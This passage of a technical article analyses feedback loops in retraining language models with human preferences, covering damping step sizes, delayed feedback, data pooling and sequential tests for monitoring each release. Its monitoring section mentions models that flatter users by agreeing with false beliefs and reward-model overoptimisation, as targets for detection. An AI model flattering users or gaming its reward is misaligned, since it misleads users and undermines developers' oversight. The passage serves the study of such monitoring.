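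Assigning each workplace or circle of friends to a single model would reduce this bias. Each group then counts as one independent observation, so the developer needs many groups. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) provides tests for such data that remain valid when researchers check the results repeatedly.

### Moving part of the way

The simplest form of damping is to move only a fraction a of the way from the current slope to the refitted one:

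φ_new = (1 − a)φ + a(1 − 2φ)

The equilibrium is still 1/3. If e is the distance from it, then

e_new = (1 − a)e − 2ae = (1 − 3a)e

The error shrinks if 1 − 3a is between −1 and 1, so a must be below 2/3. At a = 1/3 the error disappears in one round. More generally, an overshooting loop with gain k is stable for a below 2/(1 + k). The split test's interval for k went up to 2.7, so a cautious developer would keep a below 0.54.

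Late feedback lowers the limit. Suppose the developer measures how far the refit moved from the model that produced the data, but can apply this correction only one round later. Then

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − 3a·eₜ₋₁

We can find when the error shrinks by substituting eₜ = zᵗ, which gives z² − z + 3a = 0. The two solutions multiply to 3a. If 3a is above 1/4, they are complex numbers of equal size, √(3a), so the error shrinks only if 3a < 1. If 3a is 1/4 or less, both solutions lie between 0 and 1 and the error shrinks. So a must be below 1/3. At a = 1/3, which removed the error in one round without delay, the error now cycles forever through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0.

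The limit is less strict if only the refit is late and the developer averages it with the current slope. The error then follows eₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)eₜ − 2a·eₜ₋₁, and the same argument gives the limit a < 1/2. So a developer needs to know both how long the delay is and how it enters the update.

Damping can't stabilise a runaway loop, so the developer has to reduce the gain itself. If the gain is 1.5 and retraining doesn't overshoot, each damped round multiplies the error by 1 + 0.5a, which is above 1 for every positive a.

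*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) gives a step-size limit that doesn't depend on the direction of the response, but it requires ρ < 1. The largest permitted step is proportional to 1 − ρ, so it is one-fifth as large at ρ = 0.9 as at ρ = 0.5. By measuring the direction, an operator can therefore justify larger steps than this limit allows, and can show that damping would still stabilize a loop with ρ above 1.

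### What common practices cost

Several common practices damp the loop or lower its gain.

| Practice | Overshooting loop | Runaway loop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling old data | Damps it more each round | Slows the growth | Old judgements outweigh new ones |
| Separate timescales | Damps it | Slows the growth | The slower part lags behind real changes |
| Waiting for late feedback | Removes the delay | Doesn't stop the growth | A bad model stays in use for longer |
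| KL penalty to a fixed reference | Lowers the gain | Lowers the gain | The policy stays further from the best answers |
| Reference data | Lowers the gain | Lowers the gain | Collecting it, and a pull towards its content |

Pooling data from all rounds worked best in the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues. In the straight-line example, pooling gives slopes of 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.23, which then approach 1/3. But after 50 rounds of equal size, the latest data are only 2% of the total, so the reward model hardly changes if people's tastes change.

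With separate timescales, one part of the system adjusts slowly while the other keeps up with it. In the example, the developer can train the policy fully and move the reward model a fraction a of the way, or refit the reward model fully and move the policy a fraction a of the way. Either way, each round multiplies the error by 1 − 3a.

In their theory, Gauthier and colleagues assume the second arrangement, in which the reward model nearly converges between policy updates. This arrangement alone doesn't prevent alignment collapse.

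*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in a system that modifies its own instructions and tools around a frozen language model. Its formulas move the preference model by a fraction 0.5/(t + 1) in round t and the policy by 0.5/(t + 1)^0.7. In round 1,000, the preference model moves 0.05% of the way and the policy 0.4%. With steps this small, the system would be very slow to follow a change in people's preferences. Sengupta says the convergence of the combined system is a conjecture.

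Deploying less often takes fewer releases but more data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a method that collects more data before each successive release. If, ignoring constants, the k-th release uses k² new data points and has a squared error of 1/k², then reaching a squared error of 0.0001 takes 100 releases and about 340,000 data points. Redeploying after every data point takes about 10,000 releases and 10,000 data points to reach the same error. Both methods require ρ < 1.

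Waiting before each retraining can also raise the gain per round, because users have more time to respond. In the loop with memory at ε = 0.6, the gain rises from 1.2 to 1.5 if the developer waits for the data to settle.

In the straight-line example, a KL penalty strong enough to stabilise the loop keeps answers further from the ideal than damping does. *Partially Performative Prediction* proves that when a share α of the training data is reference data from outside the loop, the bound on the gain is multiplied by 1 − α. Bringing a bound of 2 below 1 therefore requires more than half of the training data to be reference data.

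If the loop already contracts, a developer can also average successive models to reduce noise. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) recommends leaving out the early models, which still depend on the starting point. The number of models to leave out and the number to average both grow in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = 0.99 requires about 50 times as many rounds as ρ = 0.5.

### Checking every version

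Damping based on one estimate can stop working when users or the product change, so developers also need to keep monitoring the loop. Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for this. A developer who runs an independent test with a 5% false-alarm rate after each of 50 harmless updates has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm.

Sequential tests avoid this problem. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines a 95% confidence sequence as a series of ranges that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size. Developers can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop whenever they choose.

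For example, suppose a developer accepts a model that agrees with users' false beliefs in at most 10% of test answers. Start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.5 after each such answer, and multiply it by 0.944 after each other answer. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1

so the score has no tendency to rise. Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives as the basis for such tests, says that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is then at most 1/20. If the true rate is 15%, the score typically reaches 20 after about 250 answers.

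This test detects when the level of flattery is bad. To detect instability, the developer would use a similar test to check whether the gap between two separately retrained groups grows. Neither test proves stability, because there may be no alarm only because there is too little data. The test answers should also come from fixed prompts, because the results could otherwise change if chatbot users began asking different questions. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), on monitoring credit models, notes that a different mix of cases can change a performance measure.

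Sequential tests can also control which updates go ahead. One of Sengupta's checks accepts a change to the system's tools or instructions only with enough evidence that it doesn't reduce performance by more than a small tolerance. Each test uses part of a fixed error budget, and the hundredth gets about 1/4,400 of the first's share. Sengupta acknowledges that this may block updates indefinitely.

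A separate check on the preference model keeps the last safe version only if there is enough evidence that the new one has drifted too far from a fixed anchor. With little data, this check lets a bad change through, while the first check blocks a good one. Sengupta left the first check out of the live coding tests because it took too long. Those tests used a neutral setting as the anchor instead of real human preferences, so they provide little evidence about RLHF.

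A developer can detect preference drift that the model causes if a randomly chosen group of users never receives updates. The developer would periodically ask this group and users who do receive them to choose between the same pairs of answers. With 10,000 people in each group and an evenly split choice, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.4 percentage points. A difference that grew over many rounds would suggest instability, while one that levelled off would suggest that preferences were settling. However, the held-out users miss real improvements and may still pick up new tastes from people who use the latest version.

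A fixed panel of outside raters can detect a loop that is converging on the wrong behaviour. The raters would judge every version's answers to the same prompts, and their ratings would stay out of the training data. If the reward model's score rose while the panel's ratings fell, that would indicate overoptimisation. Mixing in some old answers without labelling them would show whether the raters' standards had changed. The panel can't show whether users' preferences are drifting, because its members are chosen not to depend on the product.

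Release checks and rollback limit harm without making the loop stable. Suppose an error doubles each round, the saved model has an error of 0.1, and a release check blocks any version with an error above 1. The error grows from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The check blocks the next version, which has an error of 1.6, and the developer restores the saved model. This keeps the deployed error below 1 as long as the check measures it correctly, but the cycle repeats until the developer changes how the model is updated.

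Rollback also restores only part of the state. If the developer brings back the old policy but keeps the new reward model and its training data, the next round may recreate the problem. Even if the developer restores those too, users will still have any habits and expectations they formed while the bad version was in use.
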